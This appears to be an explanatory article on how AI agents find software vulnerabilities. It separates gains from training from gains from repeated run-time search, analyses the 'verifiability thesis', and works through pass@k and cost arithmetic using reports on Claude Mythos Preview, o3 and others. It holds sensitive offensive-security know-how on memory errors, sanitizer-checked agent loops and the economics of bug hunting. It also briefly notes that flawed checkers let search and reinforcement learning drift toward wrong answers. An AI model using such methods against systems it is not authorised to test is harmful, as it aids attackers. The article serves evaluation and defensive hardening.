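# Search at Run Time and Training Gains in AI Vulnerability Discovery

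## How an AI system looks for vulnerabilities

AI vulnerability discovery is the use of AI systems, today mostly large language models with programming tools, to find security flaws in software. The field changed quickly in early 2026. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says that only months earlier, open-source projects mostly saw AI-written bug reports as a nuisance. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shipped 20 to 30 security fixes in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Of the April fixes, 271 were for bugs that a single model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had found.

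Mozilla attributes the jump to much more capable models and to its engineers getting much better at steering them, running many at once, and filtering out the noise. The two causes look alike from outside because both lead to more bugs being found. The difference matters because anyone can apply a better procedure to an existing model, but a better model must first be trained. It also matters for the common claim that AI first masters tasks whose results are easy to check, since easy checking could help in training, in use, or in both.

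### From a flaw to an exploit

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do something its owner does not permit. The glossary entry *vulnerability* from NIST, the US standards institute, lists more than a dozen official definitions, most of which describe a weakness that somebody could exploit or trigger.

Suppose a small program, written in the language C, prints name badges for a conference. It sets aside 16 bytes of memory for a guest's name, enough for 15 letters and the zero byte that marks the end of a text in C. It then copies in whatever name it receives without checking the length. If the name has 40 letters, nothing in C stops the copy, and the last 25 bytes overwrite whatever the program stores next to the name. MITRE's *CWE-120*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, calls this the classic buffer overflow and gives a similar example,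 a 24-character surname going into a 20-character array. It is one kind of memory error, meaning that a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. Another common kind is use-after-free, where a program keeps using memory it has already given back.

The effect of the long name depends on what is stored after it in memory. If the next bytes are unused, the badge prints normally and nobody notices. If they hold a seat number, the badge shows the wrong seat. If they hold an address that the program needs to continue, the program follows a meaningless address and crashes, meaning that the operating system shuts it down. In that last case, the 40-letter name is a proof of concept, an input that shows that the vulnerability is real.

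An exploit has to do more than crash the program. The attacker must choose the overflowing bytes so that the program does something useful to the attacker, such as running the attacker's code. MITRE lists the main defences against this: guard values beside a buffer that reveal an overwrite, random placement of a program's parts in memory, and a ban on executing memory that should hold only data. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that their model found a flaw in the video library FFmpeg that lets an attacker write a few bytes out of bounds and crash the program, but they expect that turning it into a working exploit would be hard. Mozilla does not usually try to build exploits for the bugs it assesses. It rates a bug as high severity from the symptoms of the crash, and adds that one such bug is usually not enough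 to compromise Firefox because attackers generally need to chain several. Counts of crashes and counts of exploits therefore measure different abilities, even when both are reported as "vulnerabilities found".

### What a sanitizer reports

The silent overflow, where the badge prints normally, is easy to miss. To catch it, testers can build a sanitizer into a test version of the program, which stops the program and prints a report when it misuses memory. They usually use AddressSanitizer. According to its official documentation, LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, it combines a compiler module that inserts checks into the program with a library that works alongside the program as it runs. Among other things, it surrounds pieces of memory with forbidden strips. In the badge program, even a 16-letter name, one byte too long, now touches a forbidden strip and ends the run.

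AddressSanitizer's error report gives the type of error, the memory address, whether the program was reading or writing, how many bytes were involved, and the line of source code responsible. Where applicable, it also shows where the program reserved and released the memory. In a worked example in Trail of Bits' *Understanding AddressSanitizer* (2024), the report identifies the fifth line of a file, where a loop reads past the end of a buffer. The tool typically makes a program run at half speed, and LLVM warns against including it in software that real users run.

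After an error the program also exits with a status code that other software can read. This makes an automatic check possible, meaning a program that decides without human judgement whether a proposed result is right. The check runs the target on the input, reads the exit code and the report, and accepts or rejects the result. Anyone with the same version of the target can repeat the test. A written argument that some line of code looks dangerous can't be checked this way, so a person has to follow the reasoning. Mozilla points out that prompting a model for a "problem" is easy, while answering a plausible but wrong report is slow.

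A crash with a reproducing input is strong but not conclusive evidence of a bug. LLVM states that AddressSanitizer produces no false alarms, but newer LLVM documentation describes one of its checks, for overflows in certain containers that manage their own memory, as prone to them. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence that a program is safe, because the sanitizer checks only what the program did with one particular input. It also cannot detect a flaw such as a login page that admits the wrong person without misusing any memory.

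### One run, step by step

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed when people use the model. The model cannot open a file or start a program by itself. The software around it, called the scaffold (or "harness" in many sources), sends the model its instructions, carries out the commands in its output, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. The model and scaffold together make an agent.

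An agent on an isolated machine has the badge program's source code and a sanitizer build. Its task is to find a memory error and supply an input that demonstrates it. The model requests a list of files and opens those that handle external data. One of them contains the copy without a length check, and the model writes down a hypothesis that a name of more than 15 letters, typed into the registration form, will overflow the buffer. It writes a test that submits 40 letters, and the scaffold runs it. The test triggers no error, and the badge comes out with only the first 15 letters.

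The model then reads the code behind the form and finds that it shortens every name before passing it on. The copy operation is unsafe, but it never receives a long name from the form. The model searches for other places that call the same function and finds a bulk import, which reads guest lists from a file and doesn't shorten the names. The model writes a guest list containing one long name. This time the sanitizer stops the program and prints the line where the copy occurs. The model drafts a report and attaches the file, and the scaffold reruns the file against a fresh instance of the program before accepting the report.

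If the model couldn't run anything, it would have had to stop at its first hypothesis, and its report would have been plausible but half wrong. Real systems are also built around this cycle of guessing and testing, from Project Naptime, which Glazunov and Brand (2024) built at Google, to the scaffolds that Carlini's team and Mozilla used two years later.

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model produces an action, the environment returns a result, and both go into the agent's memory, until the check passes or the agent has used up its *N* rounds. The outer loop wipes the memory and starts over, up to *k* times. This helps when an attempt gets stuck on a bad idea, because the next attempt does not inherit it. The outer loop works only if the target can return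 to its starting state. Testers can restart a program on their own machine indefinitely, but they can't reset a live login page that locks the account after a few failures, so Wei and colleagues set *k* to 1 for such targets.

### Where improvement can enter

An agent of this kind can get better in five places.

| Place | What changes | Effect in the badge example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training produces a different model | The model proposes the import route early, or at all |
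| Instructions and tools | Prompts, debuggers, code search, the way the scaffold divides up the work | A tool that lists every caller of a function exposes the import route |
| Number of attempts | The scaffold starts again from nothing | One attempt ends at the form, another happens to begin with the import |
| Length of each attempt | More rounds and a larger token budget | The run lasts long enough to get past the first failure |
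| Filter on the output | An automatic check or a reviewing step discards reports | The mistaken report about the form never reaches a human |

The token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, and is a rough measure of the computation used. The usual score for repeated attempts is pass@k, the share of tasks that at least one of *k* independent attempts solves.

The filter lowers the false-report rate, the share of reported vulnerabilities that review does not confirm. Unlike the other parts of the system, it does not find vulnerabilities itself. Whether extra attempts are worthwhile also depends on the filter. Twenty attempts with a reliable filter may yield one good report, but without the filter somebody must sort through the results by hand.

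Only the first row of the table changes the model. Wei and colleagues group a similar list by whether the computation happens before the agent starts work or during it. They therefore put training the model on its own successes in the same group as redesigning the scaffold's workflow, since both happen in advance. But only the training can change what the model has learned, because redesigning the workflow leaves its weights unchanged.

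### Training gains and elicitation

A training gain is the improvement in score that comes from changing only the model's weights. To measure one, a tester runs the old and new models with the same scaffold, number of attempts, token budget and filter, and takes the difference in score. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compare three successive releases from each of two model families this way in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. The definition doesn't depend on why the new model scores higher, which may be because the developer trained it on security tasks or because it got better at code in general.

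Elicitation works on the other four places. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government bodies, defines it as unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after training in order to measure them. In the strict sense, it draws out what a model can already do without changing its weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists typical methods, including better prompts, access to a command line, and producing several answers and keeping the best. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. Testers who skip elicitation can badly misjudge a model. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*,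 write that some earlier evaluations of cyber ability dramatically underestimated the systems they tested.

A higher score on an old test may therefore reflect better training, more attempts, or both. Suppose an older model solved 10% of a set of tasks with one attempt at each, and a newer model solves 65% with ten attempts at each. If the older model had a 10% chance of solving each task on any attempt, ten independent attempts would have raised its score to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so none of the rise would come from training. But if it could solve only the same tenth of the tasks every time, its score would have stayed at 10% and the whole rise would be a training gain. The two published scores are consistent with either case, so the older model has to be rerun with ten attempts per task to measure the training gain.

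Even then, the training gain may not be a single number. If an old model scores 10% on a small token budget and 15% on a large one, and a new model scores 20% and 60%, the training gain is 10 points on the small budget and 45 on the large one, and both figures are correct. These numbers are invented, but McFadyen and colleagues find that newer models do usually reach higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a fixed small budget can increasingly understate progress as models improve. They recommend plotting scores against the amount of computing used and comparing model generations at equal budgets.

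A scaffold tuned for one model may suit another badly, so giving both models the same scaffold partly measures how well it fits each one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to keep scoring identical in every case, but lets prompts and settings vary when the aim is to learn what each model can do at its best. Comparing models at their best is reasonable for judging how dangerous or useful they are, but it does not isolate what training added, because the results also depend on the effort put into each scaffold.

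Even a clean training gain on an old test can mislead if the answers were in the new model's training text. Carlini and colleagues turned to previously undiscovered vulnerabilities partly for this reason, since a model cannot have memorised a flaw that no text describes. However, nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws a program contains, so researchers cannot calculate what share of them a model has found.

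## The verifiability thesis and its two readings

Several writers have proposed that the easier a task's results are to check, the sooner AI masters the task. People often give this claim, the verifiability thesis, as the reason to expect AI to be good at finding bugs. Its best-known version is "verifier's law", from Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Jason Wei, an AI researcher, is not the Wei of *Dynamic Risk Assessments*.

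### Verifier's law

The law starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. Filling in a Sudoku takes many trials, but checking it takes a moment. Other tasks are about as hard to verify as to solve. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, for example, more or less means adding them again. Jason Wei stresses that people can widen the gap by preparing, for instance by writing an answer key for a maths contest or test cases for a programming problem. A sanitizer build is this kind of preparation.

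The law has two sentences. According to the first, the "ease of training AI to solve a task" rises in proportion to "how verifiable the task is". The second predicts that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". The first claim compares tasks by how easy it is to train AI to solve them, whereas the second is about the eventual outcome and mentions neither training nor a date.

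Jason Wei then breaks verifiability into five properties. The table scores the search for memory errors on each, where the task is to produce an input that makes a C program crash under a sanitizer.

| Property | What it requires | Search for memory errors |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees which solutions are good | Holds: the same file stops the same version of the program for anyone who runs it |
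| Fast to verify | Checking a solution takes a few seconds | Usually holds, except for programs that are slow to start |
| Scalable to verify | Many solutions can go through the check at once | Holds: testers can run many copies side by side |
| Low noise | The verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution | Holds for "this is a memory error", less so for "this helps an attacker" |
| Continuous reward | It is easy to rank many solutions to one problem | Fails for a single attempt: the answer is yes or no |

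The check is noisy partly because the sanitizer reports real overflows that may be of no use to an outsider, as when only the conference's own administrator can load guest lists into the badge program. Flaws in the check itself are worse. In controlled experiments on maths, code and structured-data tasks, *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) found that realistic mistakes in a checking program made it accept whole regions of wrong answers. Both plain search and optimisation in the style of reinforcement learning then drifted into those regions. (Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks, a check scores the attempts, and the weights shift towards what scored well.) A noisy check therefore harms search as well as training. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) goes further and claims that search guided by a verifier is worth exactly as much as the verifier is sound.

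Continuous reward is the doubtful property. One agent might find the bulk import and submit a guest list with a 15-letter name, one letter too short to overflow the buffer. Another might spend its whole run in the printer settings. Both would get the same failing result from the crash check.

Jason Wei's remedy is to average yes-or-no results over many examples. If a model crashes 30 of 100 test programs and its successor crashes 40, they score 0.30 and 0.40. But this average ranks models, not solutions to one problem as his definition requires. That is enough for a developer, who trains on many tasks anyway and wants to know which changes to the weights help. It is much less useful to somebody who has pointed an agent at one program, because every score is zero until the first crash, which is what the agent was looking for. The agent does get other clues. For example, the model could infer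 from the badge that came out with 15 letters that something had shortened the name, but no automatic check turned that clue into a score.

As evidence for the law, Jason Wei observes that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. He adds that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that a benchmark without them would struggle to become popular. This last point weakens his evidence, because if researchers seldom build benchmarks for tasks that are hard to check, there are few to compare with the solved ones.

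### AlphaEvolve and the search reading

The law is about training, but its author's main example, AlphaEvolve, searches for better programs instead. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) describes this Google system as an agent that improves an algorithm by repeatedly changing its code, with feedback from one or more evaluators. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the steps. A person supplies instructions, a first version of the code and an evaluator, which is a program that scores code. The system puts earlier versions from a database into prompts, and language models write modifications. The evaluator scores the results, and only the best correct programs go back into the database for the next round. The system also keeps some variety among them so that the search does not settle too early on one idea.

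This loop does not change the language models' weights. *AgentDiscover* (2026) reports that in methods of this type the model only proposes candidates, inside a fixed search loop that people designed. Each proposal also adds to the computation required. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to a range of mathematical problems, the evaluators' computing time is directly proportional to the number of calls to the language model.

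Jason Wei calls the method a very clever form of guess-and-check. His sample problem is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one. It has all five properties, including continuous reward. A slightly smaller outer hexagon is a slightly better answer that the loop can build on, while a search for crashes has no such graded feedback.

He also remarks that this kind of work is "train=test!". Developers usually train a model on some problems and test it on others, to see whether it learned anything general. When a problem is unsolved and valuable, people care only about solving that one, so it doesn't matter whether the method has "overfitted" to it. He is using "train" loosely, because AlphaEvolve's search on the hexagon problem produces a better packing, and perhaps a reusable program for finding packings, but doesn't make the underlying model any better at the next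 problem.

So the text supports two readings. The training reading is that tasks that are easy to check are easy to train into a model's weights. The search reading is that a model can easily solve such tasks with its existing weights, by producing many candidates at run time and keeping those that pass the check (generate-and-check). The first sentence of the law fits only the training reading, while the second fits both.

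*Rethinking Verifiability*, a blog post prompted by the same examples, makes nearly the same distinction. In one scenario, the problem someone wants to solve comes with a check, as with AlphaEvolve. In the other, a check exists for a set of practice problems, often because of information that won't be available later. In contest maths, for example, an answer key makes marking trivial during training, but a user with a new problem has no key, and checking an answer may be almost as hard as deriving it. The post also notes that both scenarios involve search, since training is itself a search for a model whose answers pass the check on all the practice problems, and that the two can be combined, with a strong check in training and a weaker one in use.

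### Karpathy and Ptacek

In *Verifiability* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, states the thesis almost entirely as a claim about training. He argues that progress on a task depends mainly on how far an AI can "practice" it. The environment must be resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt). Where these conditions fail, progress has to come from generalisation from other tasks, which he hedges with "fingers crossed", or from weaker means such as imitation.

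Karpathy's three conditions apply equally to search at run time. A login page that locks the account after a few failures, for instance, prevents both practice during training and repeated attempts at run time. *The verifiability gradient*, a short online note on his essay, states that the more verifiable a task is, the more one can improve on it step by step, "through RL [reinforcement learning] at training time, or through iteration at runtime".

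In a public conversation the following spring, Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, added the condition that labs care about the task. He used some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care" to explain why a model can find unknown vulnerabilities and yet advise walking to a car wash 50 metres away. He said developers probably left many checkable environments out of training because the skills have less economic value. He also said that almost everything, even writing, can be made verifiable to some extent by using a panel of AI judges, which makes the thesis harder to refute. If so, the thesis can only predict which tasks come sooner, not which are possible.

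Thomas Ptacek, who worked for 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, applies the argument to security. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, from March 2026, he expects agents to take over most human vulnerability research, for several reasons. Models' weights already encode the documented classes of bugs and a great deal about how real software fits together. Exploits either work or don't, so trials have clear results. And an agent "never gets bored and will search forever if you tell it to". Willison (2026), a programmer who commented on the essay, summarizes these reasons as baked-in knowledge, pattern matching and brute force.

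Ptacek's main illustration is mostly about search. Nicholas Carlini, of Anthropic, told him that he starts a separate Claude run from every source file of a project, each with the same short request for an exploitable vulnerability. Carlini then gives each report to a fresh run that has to confirm it. Ptacek compares the repeated runs to pulls on a slot machine, and argues that changing the start file sends each one down a different path. Ptacek puts the success rate at almost 100% but doesn't give the counts behind it. Because the check is another run of the model rather than a sanitizer, the example shows the value of repetition and filtering more clearly than the value of an easy automatic check.

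The baked-in knowledge fits neither reading. A model can learn the documented bug classes by predicting text about them, without any check, so its skill at finding bugs isn't by itself evidence for the thesis. The person Ptacek calls the smartest vulnerability researcher he knows agreed that agents will find bugs that are variations on well-documented themes, but said that much technique has never been written down and that it remains to be seen whether agents can reproduce it. If agents' skill comes mainly from text, they should fail to reproduce undocumented technique, but if it comes from practice or search against a check, they should be able to rediscover some of it, because a crash counts as success whether or not anyone has published the method.

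### A check in training and a check in use

Considering separately where a check is available shows how the two readings differ. The memory-error cases below follow from the badge example, and the other two are invented for illustration.

| | Check available in use | No check available in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Check available in training** | Memory errors in a C program that the user can build with a sanitizer | Memory errors in the source code of a device that the user can read but not run |
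| **No check available in training** | Breaches of one firm's own rule that no account may pay out more than it took in | A password-recovery procedure that gives too much away to a patient impostor |

Both readings predict success on the C program. If the training reading is right, newer models will find more of these errors in a single attempt with the same scaffold and budget. If the search reading is right, an existing model will find more of them with more attempts, because the sanitizer identifies the attempt that worked. Both can be true, so a rise in the number of such bugs found is weak evidence for one reading over the other.

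*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) uses largely the same check in training and at run time. The check first looks for a crash or a sanitizer stop, then applies 21 detectors for signs that a test attack worked, and returns "uncertain" when it lacks clear evidence either way. Reinforcement learning uses only this strict version, since a false positive would reward the wrong behaviour. When the system repairs code at run time, a language model judges the uncertain cases, because an unresolved verdict would waste a round. The best version of a check may therefore differ between training and run time.

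With the device, the user has nothing to run, so no automatic filter can pick out the right report. The training reading still predicts better single attempts from newer models, because the skill is already in their weights. The search reading predicts that extra attempts will help very little. Test scores can hide this limit, because pass@20 counts a task as solved if any of the twenty attempts is right. A tester who knows where the flaws are may therefore see pass@20 climb well above pass@1, but a user who doesn't know can't tell which attempt is right and doesn't get that gain.

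The payment rule is the opposite case. Suppose the firm writes a test that raises an alarm whenever an account pays out too much, but no developer has trained a model on that test. Under the training reading, single attempts should succeed about as often as the model's general skill allows, and improve only as that skill does. The search reading predicts that repeated attempts will raise the success rate considerably, if some of them succeed.

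Neither reading predicts quick progress on the password-recovery procedure, whether from one attempt or from many. Any improvement there would have to transfer from other tasks. On the training reading, practice on checked bugs could help with unchecked ones, because training changes the weights the model uses on every later task, though this transfer isn't guaranteed. A search produces a bug report but leaves the model unchanged, so on the search reading alone, success with memory errors is no reason to expect success with the recovery procedure.

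In all four cases, a single attempt already includes some search, because the agent can take many steps before submitting anything. Single-attempt scores therefore isolate trained skill only under the equal conditions that define a training gain.

### From "easy to check" to "soon found"

In its short form the argument runs: bugs are easy to check, so AI will soon find them. Each reading has to supply premises that the short form leaves out. The training version, in full:

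1. An automatic check can tell cheaply and reliably whether an input triggers a memory error.
2. Developers can readily train a model on a task that has such a check.
3. Developers do train their models on this one.
4. The skill carries over to programs that were not in the training.
5. So newer models will find memory errors in the software people use.

The search version shares only the opening premise:

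1. An automatic check can tell cheaply and reliably whether an input triggers a memory error.
2. That check is available for the program in question.
3. An existing model has some real chance of success on each attempt.
4. Someone pays for enough attempts.
5. So existing models, run often enough, will find memory errors in the software people use.

The training reading depends on the unstated premise that developers train on such checks, and Karpathy effectively admits with "labs care" that this can be false. It may well be false for one prominent model, Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues write that nobody explicitly trained it for its security abilities, which emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. This is a developer's own account, and outsiders can't inspect the training. If this account is accurate, a defender of the training reading can still claim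 that developers trained the model on other checkable programming tasks and the skill spread to security. That may be true, but the argument would then depend on ordinary programming being easy to check and on transfer, rather than on bugs being easy to check. It would also apply in some degree to security flaws that have no check at all.

Under the search version, finding a bug depends on someone paying for enough runs. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* puts the computing cost of 1,000 runs with Mythos Preview at $20,000, or $20 a run. At that price, a bug that one run in a thousand finds costs $20,000 on average, which many companies and criminals can afford, while a bug that one run in a million finds costs $20 million. If a model has no chance of producing the right input, paying for more runs will not help. Ptacek wrote in February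 2026, in a post that Willison reproduces, that "money buys vuln research outcomes". He expects cheap searching to change which targets attract attention, because attackers who no longer depend on scarce experts can aim at routers and printers as well as browsers.

"Soon" is harder to justify than it looks. Jason Wei does predict a time, the next few years, but only for solvable problems with all five properties, and a search for crashes lacks the continuous one unless averages count. The second sentence of his law drops both that requirement and the date. It also covers only tasks that are possible to solve, and "possible" is ambiguous. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) points out that a task can have one definite right answer for every input and still be computationally intractable. For example, a program might crash only if its input contains the two prime factors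 of a certain enormous number. One multiplication confirms a correct input, but nobody knows a practical way for ordinary computers to find it. The prediction is too strong for such cases if "possible" means possible in principle, and it is close to true by definition if "possible" means possible for AI.

The word "them" also shifts in meaning from individual bugs to all bugs. A crash confirms that a particular bug exists, but no comparable check confirms that an agent has found every bug, so either version supports at most the claim that AI will find many.

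### When checking costs more than guessing

All of this assumes that checking a bug is easier than finding it. Jason Wei acknowledges that some tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and stating that people should eat only bison and broccoli takes seconds, while testing the diet would take years. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* that vulnerability discovery by agents is one of these tasks.

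In 300 runs, a language model, Qwen3.8-Flash, looked for vulnerabilities in open-source projects, and another AI system labelled the time spent on each step. Verifying a hypothesis took 11.1 times as long as forming one, and verification took up 73.8% of the budget. In an average run, the agent formed 32 hypotheses, began to verify 24, and abandoned 63% of those attempts, completing about nine. The 11.1 ratio comes from a single model and automatic labelling, so it may not hold exactly for other agents.

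The conflict with the thesis is partly over the meaning of "verification". Zhang and colleagues use the word for everything between a suspicion and its confirmation: tracing data through the program, working out whether an attacker's input can reach the flaw, and constructing the input that proves it. Jason Wei would count nearly all of that as solving the task. In the badge example, noticing the unchecked copy takes little effort, finding the bulk import and writing the guest list takes much more, and running the finished file under the sanitizer takes seconds. The opening premise of both versions of the thesis holds for the finished file but not for a written claim that some line looks dangerous.

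But the objection still partly applies to the search reading. A final test that is easy to run doesn't help an agent decide which of 32 hypotheses to pursue, and a wrong choice uses up budget. Zhang and colleagues turned this into a defence. They inserted decoys into programs, code that resembles known vulnerabilities but that no input can trigger. The final test, an input that crashes the program, therefore remained as reliable as before. Even so, across 33 projects and five models with equal budgets, the agents found between 38.7% and 60.4% fewer real vulnerabilities. An agent warned about possible decoys changed its strategy but still found 37.2% fewer than an agent given the same warning about a program without any.

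## More attempts and longer attempts with a reliable check

The simplest way to get better results from a model with fixed weights is to run it again. How much this helps depends mainly on *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* = 0.001, a thousand attempts give about a 63% chance of success. An even chance requires 0.999ᵏ = 0.5, so *k* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.999, or about 693 attempts.

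A tester needs *E* attempts on average to get the first success. The first attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and the tester then needs *E* more attempts on average. So *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*. If each attempt costs *c*, a success costs *c*/*p* on average. For *p* = 0.001, the average is 1,000 attempts, more than the 693 needed for an even chance, because a minority of searches run much longer. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), a framework for comparing language models by price, also uses *c*/*p* and treats it as infinite when the success rate is zero.

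| Chance per attempt, *p* | Attempts for an even chance | Attempts for a 90% chance | Average cost of a success at $20 an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 22 | $200 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 230 | $2,000 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,302 | $20,000 |
| 0.0001 | 6,932 | 23,025 | $200,000 |
| 0 | Never | Never | No finite cost |

A tester can't easily tell when a task belongs in the bottom row. If *p* is 0.001, there is a 37% chance that a thousand attempts all fail, so a long series of failures doesn't prove that further attempts are useless.

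*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), an influential early study of repeated attempts, gave models up to 10,000 tries at each problem in mathematics and programming. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of a set of programming-contest problems with one try and 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models solved none of them even with 10,000 tries, and Brown and colleagues suspect that their training had included too little code. In theory, a model that gives every possible text some probability will write the right program eventually, but that probability can be so small that the tries needed would cost more than anyone could pay.

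A benchmark score averages over tasks with different values of *p*. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the failure rate on any one problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, while the shortfall in the average score shrinks much more slowly, following a power law. This is because repeated attempts soon solve the problems with a high *p*, leaving those with a very low *p*.

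Vulnerabilities probably behave similarly. The Decoder's *Reasoning models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 are getting better* reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 found new vulnerabilities about 5% of the time, and in more than a third of projects when Anthropic repeated the tests. In a companion test on known vulnerabilities, Anthropic used 30 trials per task. If it also used 30 per project here, a uniform 5% chance would have led to success in 79% of projects, so *p* must have been far lower in some projects than in others.

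That companion test came from CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model must reproduce a known flaw from a description. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 scored 28.9% with a limit of $2 per vulnerability, and 66.7% with 30 trials and no such limit. The second test allowed both more attempts and more expensive ones, so their separate effects can't be determined from the two scores.

### Finding an answer and recognising it

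The formula counts a success even if no one can tell which attempt is correct. Brown and colleagues therefore separate coverage, their name for pass@k, from precision, the ability to pick out the correct attempts. When a program can check the answers, higher coverage means more problems solved. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct repaired 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250, using existing tests as the check. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

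The team had no such check for maths word problems, so it tried the usual substitutes, such as taking the most common answer or asking another model to score the candidates. Taking the most common answer misses a correct answer that appears only once in a thousand attempts. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the best improvement from any substitute was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

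The same problem arises with bug reports. In an invented example, one run in every thousand finds a real vulnerability and 50 produce a convincing false report. A thousand runs then give one real report among 51, and ten thousand give 10 among 510, so extra runs find more bugs without raising the proportion of reports that are real. A reliable check removes the false reports and uses some computing time. If a person has to spend $200 worth of time on each report instead, the average cost of a real vulnerability rises from $20,000 to about $30,000, or to about $120,000 if half of all runs produce a false report. The average cost is therefore *c*/*p* only for someone who can recognise a success cheaply and stop there.

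Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, describes a real search without an automatic check. He gave OpenAI's o3 model Linux kernel code containing a use-after-free he had already found by hand, and ran it 100 times. Eight runs found the flaw, 28 gave false reports, and most of the rest reported no bug. The formula gives ten such runs a 57% chance of finding the flaw at least once. But they would also produce about three false reports, and someone who didn't already know the answer would have to read all the reports. When Heelan gave the model much more code at once, only one run in 100 found the known flaw. But while reading the other reports, he came across a similar flaw he hadn't known about.

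Later work on agents found the same limit outside security. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models on a broad mix of tasks and reported a persistent "verification gap", in which agents often generate a right answer among parallel attempts but do not select it.

### What a better model is worth in attempts

When *p* is small, the number of attempts needed for a given chance of success is almost inversely proportional to *p*. An old model with *p* = 0.001 needs 693 attempts for an even chance, while a new one with *p* = 0.01 needs 69. Training that raises *p* tenfold therefore has about the same effect as making ten times as many attempts with the old model. The new model is cheaper for the same result as long as each of its attempts costs less than ten times as much.

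Heelan also ran his test on two older models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, so one run with o3 was worth about 2.7 runs with Sonnet 3.7, though with counts this small the true ratio could be quite different. Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it. If its *p* was really zero, no number of runs would have matched one o3 run, and only a different model or set-up could have helped. But its *p* may not have been zero, since a model with a *p* of 3% would also fail 100 times in a row about one time in twenty.

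A weaker model given several attempts can solve more problems for less money than a stronger model given one. Using the same scaffold for all, Brown and colleagues gave DeepSeek's cheap model five attempts at each software fault and gave the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o one attempt each. DeepSeek's model solved 29.62% of the faults for $10.80 in total, compared with 26.70% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24.00% for $39 with GPT-4o. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that extra computation at run time can let small models outperform larger ones on hard reasoning tasks, though this depends on the task and on the method of search or verification.

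Brown and colleagues also plotted coverage against the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale. Models from the same family produced curves of much the same shape, shifted sideways. A sideways shift on this scale multiplies the number of attempts, so a weaker model needed a roughly constant multiple of the attempts a better model in its family needed, whatever the target score. The Pythia models were an exception on contest problems, because they solved none and multiplying their attempts would not reach any target.

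A large one-time spend on training can lower the sampling cost of every bug found afterwards. At $20 an attempt, raising *p* from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers the average cost of a bug from $20,000 to $2,000, so an extra $18 million in training would pay for itself after 1,000 bugs. Someone with a single program to search should therefore usually buy more attempts, but a developer whose model will search thousands of programs has good reason to train. This assumes that training raises *p* on the tasks in question, which it doesn't always do. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection.

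### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

Carlini and colleagues report what a search with a reliable check cost. They ran Mythos Preview in their scaffold about a thousand times to look for vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The most serious flaw they found was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responds to ordinary network connections. The runs cost under $20,000 in total, and the one that found this flaw cost under $50.

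Carlini and colleagues point out that the smaller figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The cost of finding the bug should therefore include the runs that failed.

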